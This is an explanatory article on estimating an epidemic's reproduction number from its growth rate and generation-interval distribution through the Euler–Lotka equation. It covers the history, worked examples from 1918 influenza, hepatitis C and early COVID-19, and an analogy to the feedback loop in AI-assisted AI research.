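# Inferring a reproduction number from growth rate and generation interval, in epidemics and in AI research

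## Growth rate, reproduction number and generation interval

The reproduction number of an infectious disease is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Epidemiologists can seldom count it directly, so early in an outbreak they infer it from how fast cases are multiplying and how long one infection takes to lead to the next. Demographers use the same mathematics for human populations, with mothers and daughters in place of patients and the people they infect. In 2026 some writers on artificial intelligence applied the same terms to another feedback loop, in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems. Whether the inference also works for AI research depends on what it assumes about epidemics.

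### A small outbreak

In this invented outbreak of seven people, each date is the day a person caught the infection, and each branch runs from one person to someone they infected.

```
A  1 March
├── B  6 March
│   ├── D  10 March
│   ├── E  12 March
│   └── F  14 March
└── C  8 March
    └── G  14 March
```

Suppose that A, B and C have since recovered. A infected two people, B infected three and C infected one, so they infected an average of two people each. That average is the **reproduction number**, R. We leave D, E, F and G out of the average for now because they may still infect others. A real estimate would need far more than three people.

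The **generation interval**, also called the generation time, is the time between one person becoming infected and that person infecting someone else. Each interval is measured between two people, so one person can be part of several. B, for example, is part of four: A infected B after five days, and B infected D after four days, E after six and F after eight. The six intervals in the tree range from four to eight days, with a mean of six. For a real disease, the intervals form a probability distribution, as Thomas (2021) explains in *Why the generation time of COVID-19 is important*.

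The **growth rate**, r, is the proportional increase in new cases per unit of time across a whole outbreak. When r is constant, new cases grow exponentially, in proportion to e^(rt), and their doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, or about 0.69/r. If a health office counts 100 new cases on one day, 200 six days later and 400 six days after that, the doubling time is six days and r is about 0.116 per day. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) uses the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example. The median early growth rate across 45 large American cities was 0.20 per day, which corresponds to a doubling time of about three and a half days.

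The *basic* reproduction number, R₀, is the number of people a typical case infects when everyone else is susceptible. The *effective* reproduction number, usually written R, is the number a typical case infects in the actual population, where some people may be immune. If R₀ is 4 and half the people a patient meets are immune, R is 2. R also changes with behaviour. Dushoff (2018), in *Generation intervals and outbreak fitting*, writes it as the product of three factors: the number of contacts an infectious person has per day, the probability that a contact passes on the infection, and the number of days the infection lasts. Ten contacts a day, a 2% chance of infection at each and ten infectious days give an R of 2, and halving any of the three would halve R.

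### Why r is easy to observe and R is not

To find r, a health office needs only a series of case counts. They need not even be complete. If doctors detect one infection in five, and go on detecting one in five, the recorded cases double exactly as fast as the true ones. (If testing expands during the outbreak, the counts grow faster than the disease does, so r has its own pitfalls.)

Finding R by counting requires knowing who infected whom. In the invented outbreak, the branches of the tree show this. Without the branches, only a list of dates remains: 1, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 14 March. The same dates fit a tree in which A infected all six of the others, at intervals averaging nearly ten days, while B and C infected nobody. They also fit many trees between that one and the original.

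Data from real outbreaks look much more like the list than the tree. Wallinga and Lipsitch point out that at the start of an epidemic of a new disease, daily counts of new cases are likely to be the only information about how well it transmits. Contact tracers reconstruct some pairs of infector and infected, but rarely with confidence. Almost nobody knows the day they were infected. Doctors see the start of symptoms or a positive test instead, and some people who pass on COVID-19 never have symptoms. So epidemiologists estimate r from the counts, estimate the generation interval from the pairs that tracers have found, and calculate R from the two.

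### What people want R for

One use of R is as a threshold, since a disease can invade a population only if R is above one. With R at 2, a hundred cases lead to two hundred and then four hundred, while with R at 0.5 they lead to fifty, then twenty-five, and the outbreak fades out. Checking the threshold doesn't require calculating R, at least where all new cases come from earlier cases in the same population. As Thomas notes, R is above one whenever r is positive and below one whenever r is negative, whatever the generation interval.

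The size of R matters because it sets how much work control will take. Suppose that some measure prevents a fraction p of all transmission. Each case then infects R(1 − p) people instead of R, and the outbreak shrinks once that product is below one. Rearranged, the condition is

p > 1 − 1/R.

To make an epidemic shrink, control measures have to prevent more than half of all transmission if R is 2, more than three quarters if R is 4, and just over a fifth if R is 1.25. The growth rate alone doesn't determine this fraction. A health minister who knows only that cases double every six days can tell how soon the hospitals will fill up, but not whether closing the schools would be enough to stop the epidemic.

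### Speed is not the same as reproduction

Diseases whose cases double every six days can differ widely in how many people each case infects. Assume for simplicity that every generation interval of a given disease has the same length. If the interval is six days, cases double once per generation, so each case must infect two people on average. If it is twelve days, cases double twice per generation, so each case must infect four. If it is three days, cases take two generations to double, so each case must infect about 1.41 people, since 1.41 times 1.41 is about 2.

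| Generation interval | R that doubles cases every six days | Transmission that control must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.41 | 29% |
| 6 days | 2 | 50% |
| 12 days | 4 | 75% |
| 18 days | 8 | 88% |

All four diseases would produce the same case counts each week. A city could stop the three-day disease with moderate restrictions, but would have to prevent nearly all transmission to stop the eighteen-day disease. Real generation intervals vary from one transmission to the next, which changes the figures somewhat. The Euler–Lotka equation accounts for this variation by linking r and R to the whole distribution of intervals.

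Real diseases differ in the same way. Dushoff puts the time scale of growth, 1/r, at about one month for Ebola and about eighteen months for HIV in sub-Saharan Africa, which correspond to doubling times of roughly three weeks and one year. The slides give a basic reproduction number of 5.66 for an HIV epidemic and use values between 1.5 and 2.5 for Ebola. HIV spread much more slowly than Ebola, but on those figures each case infected more people. This is possible because a person with untreated HIV can infect others for years.

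Whether a short generation interval is good or bad news therefore depends on whether we already know R or r. If we know R, a shorter interval means faster growth: when each case infects two people, the outbreak doubles every three days with a three-day interval and every twelve days with a twelve-day interval. If we know r, a shorter interval means a smaller R, so the outbreak is easier to stop. Julia Gog, a mathematical biologist whom Thomas interviewed, offers a way to remember this: "if the generations are less frequent, each generation needs to do more work."

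Some people caught Ebola at funerals, from the bodies of the dead. Adding this route to a model that left it out could make Ebola seem more dangerous, because there is an extra source of infection, or less dangerous, because transmission turns out to be slower. According to Dushoff, which argument is right depends on which quantity the data determine. In the West African outbreak, the case counts fixed r. Including the late infections at funerals lengthens the average generation interval but leaves r unchanged, so the estimate of R has to go up.

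Errors in the generation interval can affect policy. Scientists estimated from traced clusters in China and Singapore in early 2020 that the mean generation interval of COVID-19 was between three and five days. If an outbreak doubles every six days, again with equal intervals, a three-day interval gives an R of 1.41 and means control must prevent 29% of transmission, while a five-day interval gives an R of 1.78 and raises that figure to 44%. Assuming too long an interval therefore makes a growing epidemic look harder to control than it is. In a shrinking epidemic, Gog warns, the same mistake makes R look too low and lifting restrictions look safer than it is. But a short interval can leave contact tracers less time to reach people before they infect someone else.

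### The AI research loop

The AI research loop is the feedback in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme form of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. An explosion requires each new machine to design a better one in turn, without the gains dwindling along the way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of this process, also allows for less dramatic outcomes. The loop might instead raise the speed of progress by some multiple, or its gains might quickly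 fizzle out.

AI systems now do much of the work in AI research. According to the *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. AI systems have done less well at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which leading models tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement given by the human researchers' technique.

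The most direct outside evidence on the loop concerns its speed. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the estimate.

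A reproduction number, R, shows whether the loop can sustain itself, which even a precise figure for the speed-up would leave open. If each improvement made with AI's help leads to further improvements half its size, one unit of progress from new money or chips grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units. AI has then doubled the pace of research, but R is only 0.5, so progress would die away if the money and chips were cut off. With R above one, each round of improvements would lead to a larger round, and progress would keep building without any growth in outside support until something else limited it. Knowing which case describes AI research today would help people decide how urgently to prepare.

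Rapid growth in AI research does not by itself show that R is above 1, as it would in a closed epidemic, because companies keep adding money, chips and staff from outside the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* borrows the term "generation time" from population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions for the time one trip around the loop takes. Epidemiologists calculate R from a growth rate and a generation time, but they also have a definition of a case, and AI researchers have not agreed on what would count as one.

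## The Euler–Lotka equation, step by step

When every generation interval has the same length, R is the factor by which an outbreak multiplies in one interval. Real intervals vary, so today's infections come from people who were themselves infected on many different days. The Euler–Lotka equation accounts for this by grouping today's infections by how long ago the infector was infected. Wallinga and Lipsitch derive it first for mothers and daughters, then apply it to infections.

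### Counting births by the age of the parent

Each new infection counts as a birth, and *b(t)* is the number of births per day at time *t*. The age of an infection, *a*, is the number of days since the person caught it. Let *n(a)* be the average rate at which people infect others *a* days after catching the disease. The average includes people who have recovered or died by then.

The number of people who caught the disease a days ago is b(t − a). Together they now cause b(t − a) n(a) new infections per day. Adding up these contributions over all ages gives every birth happening now:

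b(t) = ∫ b(t − a) n(a) da.

This is the **renewal equation**. All integrals in the derivation run over every age from zero up. For a human population, demographers calculate n(a) by multiplying two quantities that they can look up separately: the probability that a girl survives to age a, and the number of daughters per year that a woman of that age has.

### From the renewal equation to R

Adding up n(a) over a whole lifetime gives the total number of offspring, which is R:

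R = ∫ n(a) da.

Dividing n(a) by R leaves a function that adds up to one. This is the generation-interval distribution, g(a). So n(a) = R g(a), where R is how many offspring an individual has and g describes when they arrive. The renewal equation becomes

b(t) = R ∫ b(t − a) g(a) da.

Now suppose that births have been growing exponentially at a constant rate r. Then births a days ago were smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ra), so b(t − a) = b(t) e^(−ra). Substituting this gives

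b(t) = R ∫ b(t) e^(−ra) g(a) da.

Today's births, b(t), are the same whatever the value of a, so they come out of the integral and cancel from both sides. Dividing by R leaves the **Euler–Lotka equation**:

1/R = ∫ g(a) e^(−ra) da.

The factor e^(−ra) gives less weight to older infections because a growing outbreak has fewer of them than new ones. People infected six days ago may be just as infectious today as people infected two days ago, but there are fewer of them. Transmission that happens late in an infection therefore adds less to today's total, and R has to be larger to produce the same growth. In a shrinking outbreak, r is negative and the factor is greater than one, since there were more new infections in the past than there are now.

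An exponential is the natural guess for a solution to the renewal equation, as Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025) explain in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*. The equation is the same on every date, and doubling all past births doubles present births. An exponential fits such an equation because shifting it in time only multiplies it by a constant.

### An example by hand

Suppose that each person causes half of their infections exactly two days after catching the disease and half exactly six days after, and that the outbreak grows at r = 0.2 per day. With only two possible intervals, the integral becomes a sum of two terms:

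1/R = ½ e^(−0.4) + ½ e^(−1.2) = ½ × 0.670 + ½ × 0.301 = 0.486,

so R is about 2.06, and control would have to prevent a little over 51% of transmission.

Counting infections confirms this. If 1,000 people catch the disease today, then 670 caught it two days ago and 301 caught it six days ago. Each person in those two earlier groups causes an average of 1.03 infections today, half of 2.06. The 670 people cause 690 infections and the 301 people cause 310, for a total of 1,000.

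The same disease doesn't grow at 0.2 per day from the start. Suppose 100 people bring it into a city on day 0, and nobody there had it before. The number of new infections on any later day is 1.03 times the sum of the numbers two days earlier and six days earlier.

| Day | New infections | Multiple of the count two days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 103 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 106 | 1.03 |
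| 6 | 212 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 324 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 443 | 1.37 |
| 12 | 674 | 1.52 |
| 14 | 1,027 | 1.52 |
| 16 | 1,513 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 2,251 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 3,375 | 1.50 |
| 22 | 5,031 | 1.49 |

At r = 0.2, infections multiply by e^0.4, or 1.49, every two days. The outbreak's two-day growth factor stays within 2% of 1.49 from day 16 onwards but varies widely before then, although R is 2.06 throughout. An epidemiologist who estimated r from the counts on days 0 and 4 would calculate an R of 1.06, but would get 3.20 using days 4 and 6.

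The renewal equation itself holds even while growth is uneven. Wallinga and Lipsitch rearrange it to get R at any moment from the full history of cases:

R(t) = b(t) / ∫ b(t − a) g(a) da.

On day 6, the denominator is half of 106 plus half of 100, or 103, and 212 divided by 103 is 2.06. Every later row gives the same answer. However, this calculation requires the earlier counts as well as g, while the Euler–Lotka equation requires only r and g.

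### Why the threshold does not depend on g

The Euler–Lotka equation can be written as R = 1/φ(r), where φ(r) is the integral ∫ g(a) e^(−ra) da. When r is zero, the discount factor e^(−ra) is one at every age, so φ(0) is the total of g, which is one. Raising r makes e^(−ra) smaller at every age above zero, and g is never negative, so φ(r) falls as r rises. It is therefore below one for positive r and above one for negative r. Its reciprocal, R, is above one exactly when r is positive, equal to one when r is zero, and below one when r is negative.

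The proof requires only that g be a probability distribution of positive intervals. Bouros, Gavaghan and colleagues (2025), in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, run the argument in the opposite direction, from R to the sign of r. Because φ is strictly decreasing, at most one value of r satisfies the equation for a given R.

Diekmann and colleagues note an exception. If g has a "fat tail", meaning that extremely long intervals are not rare enough, the integral can become infinite for negative r before the equation balances, so no constant r solves it. Such an outbreak with R below one still dies out, but it never settles into exponential decline.

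Without some knowledge of g, a steadily growing case count shows only that R is above one. Cases of the four diseases all doubled every six days, but their R values ranged from 1.41 to 8.

### What the derivation assumes

Both the threshold rule and the calculation of R rest on conditions that are easy to lose sight of in the algebra.

- Growth is steady. The step that replaces b(t − a) with b(t) e^(−ra) is valid only if r has been constant for at least as long as the intervals that matter. The first two weeks of the invented outbreak fail this test.
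- The distribution g stays fixed. If patients begin to isolate as soon as they have symptoms, the later transmissions disappear, and intervals that tracers measured the month before no longer apply.
- Every birth has a parent inside the population. The renewal equation has no term for imported cases, so the calculation treats them as somebody's offspring and R comes out too high. AI research plainly doesn't meet this condition.
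- Individuals are alike, or the mix of different kinds is stable. Children may meet more people than adults do, and may pass on an infection sooner. One average g can serve for both once their shares of new infections stop changing. Bouros and colleagues treat the general case by giving each group its own renewal equation and linking the groups through a matrix of contacts.
- There are enough cases to average over. Both R and n(a) are averages, and an outbreak with an R of 2 can still die out if the first few patients happen to infect nobody.
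- Depletion is negligible. Growing immunity lowers R, so R stays constant only while few people have caught the disease.

The last two conditions conflict, since one requires many cases and the other requires few. Diekmann and colleagues assume a phase in which both hold, when many people have the disease but are still a small fraction of the population. A new disease in a large country may spend weeks in that phase, while an outbreak on a ship may skip it.

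### From Euler to epidemiology

The equation is older than the study of epidemics as a mathematical subject. Euler, in *General Researches on the Mortality and the Multiplication of the Human Race* (1760), considered a population whose annual births multiply by a constant factor, here written q. Let M be the number of people alive, N the number of births this year, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on the fractions of newborns who survive one, two and three years. Then

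M/N = 1 + s₁/q + s₂/q² + s₃/q³ + …

Each term is the number of people of one age for every birth this year. In a survival table that Euler took from Kersseboom's observations, 36.2% of children reach the age of fifty. If births grow by 1% a year, there are only about 22 fifty-year-olds for every 100 newborns, because there were fewer births fifty years ago. In the same memoir, Euler prices life annuities with almost the same series, with the interest rate in place of population growth. He also assumed that births are proportional to the number of people alive, whatever their ages. The series is therefore a special case of the Euler–Lotka equation, in which people of every age have children at the same rate.

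Euler stated that the method does not apply to plague, war, famine or new colonies, and that it works best in a place where everyone born there stays and no one moves in from elsewhere.

Alfred Lotka reached the general equation in stages. According to Véron's *Alfred J. Lotka and the Mathematics of Population*, Lotka worked out in a short 1907 note how birth rates, death rates and the mix of ages are related when conditions are constant and migration is negligible. In 1911, Lotka and the mathematician F. R. Sharpe argued that this mix is "stable", meaning that a population returns to it after a disturbance. Samuelson (1976), in *Resolving a Historical Confusion in Population Analysis*, credits them with first establishing that fixed birth and death rates at each age lead to steady exponential growth, though Euler had glimpsed this in private correspondence.

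Lotka later wrote that the 1911 proof covered only small disturbances. A 1922 paper, reprinted in Spanish in Lotka's *Demografia matematica* (1973), extends the proof to large ones. Lotka drew the population's actual age distribution as a curve, then drew two curves of the stable shape, one touching it from below and the other from above. Both outer curves grow at the same rate r. Once the original generation has died out, the actual curve lies strictly between them, so Lotka could draw a closer pair. Repeating this step shows that the age distribution approaches the stable shape. The proof assumes that birth rates at each age do not depend much on the mix of ages. The invented outbreak in the table settles down by the same process, with ages of infection in place of ages of people.

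Lotka and Louis Dublin showed in 1925 how far a real population could be from that state. Among white women in the United States in 1920, there were 23.40 births and 12.41 deaths per thousand, so births exceeded deaths by 10.99 per thousand a year. That difference was the wrong r for the equation, because immigration and the higher birth rates of earlier decades had left more adults at ages when people have children and seldom die than a settled population would have. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), in *Alfred Lotka, Mathematical Demographer*, describes the growth rate that Dublin and Lotka calculated for a closed, settled population as surprisingly low.

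In 1927, W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published a renewal equation for epidemics that also allowed for depletion. According to Diekmann and colleagues, it reduces to Lotka's equation when only a small fraction of the population has caught the disease. Epidemiologists nevertheless continued to use several formulas for getting R from r, which could give quite different answers. Wallinga and Lipsitch wrote the Euler–Lotka equation in terms of g and showed that each of those formulas was the same equation with a different choice of g. They also pointed out that the integral is the moment generating function of g, which statisticians have already worked out for the common distributions.

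### Two clocks

R measures growth per generation and r measures growth per day. Véron reports that the French statistician Raoul Husson criticised the demographers' version of R in 1931 for leaving out time, since two populations can have the same R even if one has its children much younger. Converting between R and r is harder because generations overlap. In the invented outbreak of seven people, G caught the disease on 14 March. If D had also infected someone that day, the day's new cases would have belonged to two different generations.

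*The two-clock problem in population dynamics* (Öcal and Stumpf, 2025) gives a general way to convert between the growth rate and the reproduction number. The classical equation treats each generation interval as an independent draw from the distribution g. The general method also works when intervals and offspring numbers depend on what came before, which could happen if infections with a fast-spreading strain caused infections that also spread fast.

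They follow single lines of descent. Start with the first case, choose one of its offspring at random, then one of that person's offspring, and so on for k generations. Let t be the time the line takes to get there, and let w be the product of the numbers of offspring at each step, so that a line through large families counts for more. The average of w is then the expected size of generation k. The growth rate r is the value for which the average of w e^(−rt) neither grows nor shrinks exponentially as k increases:

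lim (1/k) log E[w e^(−rt)] = 0, as k → ∞.

If the intervals are independent, each generation multiplies the average by R φ(r). The average stays constant only if R φ(r) = 1, which is the Euler–Lotka equation again.

Their approach also gives the discount factor a second meaning. Suppose health officials isolate infected people at random, at a constant rate r per day. Then e^(−ra) is the chance that someone has not been isolated a days after catching the disease, and R φ(r) is the average number of people each case infects. The equation sets this number to one, so isolating people at the outbreak's growth rate is just enough to stop it growing. In the two-and-six-day example, isolation at 0.2 per day leaves 67% of people unisolated after two days and 30% after six, and each case infects one other person on average. Officials need only r to find this isolation rate, though they would also need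 g to find R.

Inheritance can substantially change the calculated R. Öcal and Stumpf give a formula for a disease in which each person infects others after a latency period that partly resembles their infector's. If R is 2 and latency periods average six days along a random line of descent, with a standard deviation of one day, the formula gives a doubling time of 5.9 days when successive periods are unrelated and 4.6 days when their correlation is 0.9. Growth is faster with the correlation because the faster lines outgrow the slower ones and pull the average latency across all cases down to about 4.6 days. Someone who observed that faster growth but used the six-day average in the classical equation would calculate an R of about 2.5. Using the intervals found across the actual population gives the correct value of 2.

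## How the shape of the distribution changes the answer

Two diseases can have the same growth rate and the same mean generation interval but different reproduction numbers, because R depends on the whole distribution g in the Euler–Lotka equation. Epidemiologists rarely know g in full, so they usually assume a standard shape that makes the integral easy to solve and derive a formula for R from it. Every such formula uses the growth rate r and the mean interval T, and the formulas differ mainly in the assumed spread of individual intervals around that mean.

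### Formulas for R

The simplest epidemic models divide people into susceptible, infectious and recovered. Anyone who catches the disease becomes infectious at once, infects others at a constant rate, and has the same chance of recovering each day however long they have been ill. Transmissions then thin out exponentially as an infection ages, with g(a) = (1/T) e^(−a/T). The Euler–Lotka integral for this function is 1/(1 + rT), so

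R = 1 + rT.

Many infections begin with a latent stage, in which the person cannot yet infect anyone. Suppose that this stage lasts T₁ days on average and the infectious stage T₂ days, and that the daily chance of leaving each stage is constant. The generation interval is then the sum of two independent waiting times. Since e^(−r(x+y)) is e^(−rx) times e^(−ry), the integral splits into a product, and

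R = (1 + rT₁)(1 + rT₂).

T₁ and T₂ add up to T, so multiplying out gives 1 + rT + r²T₁T₂. The latent stage adds the last term, which is largest when the two stages are equally long.

The same reasoning works for any number of stages. With m stages averaging T/m days each, and transmission only in the last, R is (1 + rT/m)^m. More stages make the total more regular, because a long wait in one stage tends to offset a short wait in another. Statisticians measure this regularity with the squared coefficient of variation, κ, which is the variance of the intervals divided by the square of their mean. For m equal stages κ is 1/m, so

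R = (1 + rκT)^(1/κ).

This is the formula for the gamma distribution, which also covers values of κ that don't correspond to a whole number of stages. Thomas (2023) notes in *What is the generation time of a disease?* that epidemiologists often use this distribution for generation intervals. Dushoff likens the formula to compound interest. A bank that pays interest of rT in one instalment multiplies a deposit by 1 + rT. If it splits the same interest into more and more instalments, the multiple rises towards e^(rT).

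If the intervals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

R = exp(rT − ½r²σ²).

Wallinga and Lipsitch take this version from Dublin and Lotka's 1925 paper on the American population. It is an approximation, because a bell curve has a tail below zero, where people would infect others before catching the disease. The tail hardly matters when σ is small. But once rT exceeds 2/κ, the formula gives an R below one for a growing epidemic, which is impossible.

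Finally, if every interval has the same length, σ and κ are zero and

R = e^(rT).

The gamma formula is convenient for comparing shapes because it ranges from a fixed generation interval at κ = 0 to an exponentially distributed one at κ = 1.

| rT | R if κ = 1 (exponential) | R if κ = 0.5 | R if κ = 0.25 | R if κ = 0 (equal intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.57 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
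| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
| 1.92 | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.80 | 6.82 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 9.38 | 20.09 |

### Why equal intervals give the largest R

In every row of the table, R rises as the intervals become more alike, because an early transmission raises the average discount factor more than an equally late one lowers it. In the earlier two-and-six-day example, with r = 0.2 per day, the discount factors averaged 0.486. If everyone passed the disease on after exactly four days, the mean of two and six, the factor would be 0.449. Each case would then have to infect 2.23 people, instead of 2.06, to sustain the same growth.

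Jensen's inequality makes this general. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height of several points is at least the height of the curve at their average position. The curve e^(−ra), plotted against a, bends upwards whenever r is not zero. So the average of e^(−ra) over all the intervals is at least e^(−rT), and since that average is 1/R,

R ≤ e^(rT).

R is at most e^(rT), and equals it only if all the generation intervals are the same length. This upper bound also holds in a shrinking epidemic, where R lies between zero and e^(rT).

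In a growing epidemic, R must be greater than one, but the growth rate and mean generation interval alone don't imply any higher minimum. For example, with the same growth rate and the same mean of four days, R is only 1.07 if 95% of transmissions happen within about two and a half hours and the other 5% happen after 78 days. The late transmissions keep the mean at four days but add almost nothing to today's cases. R can be made arbitrarily close to one, with the mean unchanged, by making the early transmissions earlier and the late ones rarer and later.

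Knowing the standard deviation as well rules out such extremes. For a given T and κ, the smallest possible R comes from a distribution in which a share κ/(1 + κ) of transmissions happen immediately and all the others after (1 + κ)T days. Putting that into the Euler–Lotka equation gives

R ≥ (1 + κ) / (κ + e^(−(1+κ)rT)).

When κ is small this floor can lie close to the ceiling, even for someone who knows nothing else about the shape.

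### Influenza in 1918

Wallinga and Lipsitch applied the formulas to the 1918 pandemic. They combined the median growth rate in the American cities, 0.20 per day, with intervals that Hirotsu and colleagues had recorded in Japanese households and published in 2004. Each interval runs from the start of the first patient's symptoms to the start of another household member's. Wallinga and Lipsitch left out people who fell ill at the same time as the first patient or had probably caught the virus from someone other than that patient. The remaining intervals had a mean of 2.85 days and a standard deviation of 0.93 days, so rT is 0.57.

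| Assumed shape | R | Transmission that control must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.57 | 36% |
| Latent stage, then infectious stage | 1.65 | 39% |
| Latent stage, then two infectious stages | 1.66 | 40% |
| Observed histogram | 1.73 | 42% |
| All intervals equal | 1.77 | 43% |

For the histogram, they treated transmissions as evenly spread within each bar and added up the discounted bars. With bars that run from a₀ to a₁, a₁ to a₂ and so on, and a share yᵢ of the intervals in bar i,

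R = r / Σ yᵢ (e^(−raᵢ₋₁) − e^(−raᵢ)) / (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁).

They considered 1.73 perhaps the most accurate of the five. The standard deviation supports this choice, because with κ at about 0.11, any distribution with the observed mean and standard deviation gives an R between 1.73 and 1.77. The first three models give a lower R because their intervals vary too much. An exponential distribution with a mean of 2.85 days has a standard deviation of 2.85 days, three times the observed value. Even with two equally long stages, the standard deviation is 2.0 days, and adding a second infectious stage of the same length only lowers it to 1.9.

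The spread among the five answers is small in practical terms. If a city planned for an R of 1.57 but the true value was 1.73, it would aim to prevent 36% of transmission when it needed to prevent 42%. That difference could decide whether the epidemic grows or shrinks, but the city would use the same kinds of measures in either case. A larger doubt, which no choice of formula can settle, is whether intervals in modern Japanese households resemble those in American cities in 1918.

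### When the shape matters

For hepatitis C, the choice of formula changes the whole picture. Wallinga and Lipsitch use figures from Pybus and colleagues (2001): a growth rate of 0.096 per year and a mean generation interval of about 20 years. The exponential formula gives an R of 2.9 and the equal-interval formula gives 6.8. Control would have to prevent 66% of transmission in the first case and 85% in the second. (Wallinga and Lipsitch once print the growth rate as 0.96, but their calculations use 0.096. At 0.96, equal intervals would mean that each patient infects more than 200 million people.)

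The effect of the distribution's shape depends on rT, the growth rate multiplied by the mean generation interval. For influenza, rT is 0.57, so cases not quite double within one mean interval. Hepatitis C spreads far more slowly, but its interval is long enough that rT is 1.92 and cases double almost three times. A larger rT means more discounting over a generation, so it matters more whether a transmission comes early or late.

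When rT is small, every shape gives roughly

R ≈ 1 + rT + ½(1 − κ)(rT)².

Only the last term depends on κ. When rT is 0.1, changing κ from one to zero raises R by about 0.005. When rT is 1, the approximation is already rough, but the exact formulas show that the same change raises R by about 0.72.

*Strength, speed and quickness* (Dushoff, 2020) gives mean generation intervals of about two weeks for Ebola and four years for HIV in sub-Saharan Africa. With the growth time scales mentioned earlier, one month for Ebola and eighteen months for HIV, rT is around 0.5 for Ebola, and R lies between 1.5 for exponential intervals and 1.65 for equal ones. For HIV, rT is around 2.7, and the same two formulas give 3.7 and 14. An epidemiologist could therefore estimate R fairly well from the growth rate and mean interval for Ebola, but not for HIV. In AI research too, the shape of g can be ignored only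 if growth within one generation is modest.

Wallinga and Lipsitch give a rule for when e^(rT) is accurate enough. Under the bell-curve formula, R is e^(rT) multiplied by exp(−½r²σ²), so it is less than 5% below e^(rT) as long as rσ is under 0.32. Since the doubling time is 0.693/r, this means the standard deviation σ must be less than 46% of the doubling time. The 1918 influenza easily meets this condition, because its doubling time was about 3.5 days, 46% of that is 1.6 days, and its standard deviation was 0.93 days. Hepatitis C cases double every 7.2 years, so the intervals would need a standard deviation below 3.3 years around a mean of 20, which seems unlikely for an infection that people can carry for decades.

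The rule also holds for gamma-distributed intervals, because the gamma formula always gives a higher R than the bell-curve formula in a growing epidemic with the same T and σ. The rule can fail for more lopsided distributions when rT is large.

### Estimating R from the mean and variance

In an outbreak, nobody has enough traced pairs to draw g accurately, but a few dozen may be enough to estimate its mean and variance roughly. Park, Champredon and colleagues (2019), in *A practical generation-interval-based approach to inferring the strength of epidemics*, tested whether the mean and variance are enough to estimate R from r. They put both into the gamma formula and compared the results with the exact relationship between r and R for intervals based on Ebola, measles and rabies.

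According to Dushoff, a co-author, the team simulated Ebola generation intervals using data and methods from a World Health Organization report, which had assumed gamma distributions. They also tried lognormal distributions, which have heavier tails and so should be harder for a gamma formula to match. Because the intervals were simulated, they knew the correct R for every growth rate. The measles comparison ran up to an rT of 3, where the choice of κ matters a great deal. For rabies, the team fitted the gamma curve twice, once from the mean and variance and once by maximum likelihood, which uses every recorded interval.

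Park and colleagues concluded from three diseases that the gamma approximation is often sufficient and gives robust estimates of R. Three is a small number, so the qualifier "often" is needed. Dushoff summarizes the result by saying that the mean alone is not enough, but the mean and the coefficient of variation together may be. He names syphilis and sexually transmitted Ebola as cases where the method fails, as one would expect, since both can combine very short intervals with very long ones.

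Dushoff summarises g in a single number, an "effective" generation time, defined as the length that all intervals would need to have for e^(rT) to give the right R. For the two-and-six-day disease it is 3.6 days, a little under the mean of four. If hepatitis C had exponential intervals with a mean of 20 years, its effective generation time would be 11 years. This number changes with the growth rate, sometimes by a lot, so an estimate from one outbreak may not suit a faster one. For many diseases, the value of κ that makes the gamma formula exact changes very little with r, so it is more useful to report T and κ.

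### Why early COVID-19 estimates disagreed

Between 23 and 26 January 2020, seven research groups published estimates of R₀ for the outbreak in Wuhan. The lead authors were Bedford, Imai, Liu, Read, Riou, Zhao and Majumder. Most of the groups relied on similar case reports, yet their main estimates ranged from about 2 to more than 5. Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, traced the disagreement to three quantities: r, T and κ. Few of the groups had reported the growth rate, so Park and colleagues recovered it by running the gamma formula backwards:

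r = (R^κ − 1)/(κT).

The last column below applies this formula to the central value of each estimate. For Majumder's group, which used equal intervals, it shows the rate that Park and colleagues adopted.

| Lead author | Reported R₀ | Assumed T (days) | Assumed κ | Implied r (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedford | 1.5–3.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Imai | 2.6 | 8.4 | not reported; 0.5 used here | 0.15 |
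| Liu | 2.92 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Read | 3.8 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Riou | 2.2 | 7–14 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Zhao | 5.47 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Majumder | 2.0–3.1 | 6–10 | 0 | 0.11 |

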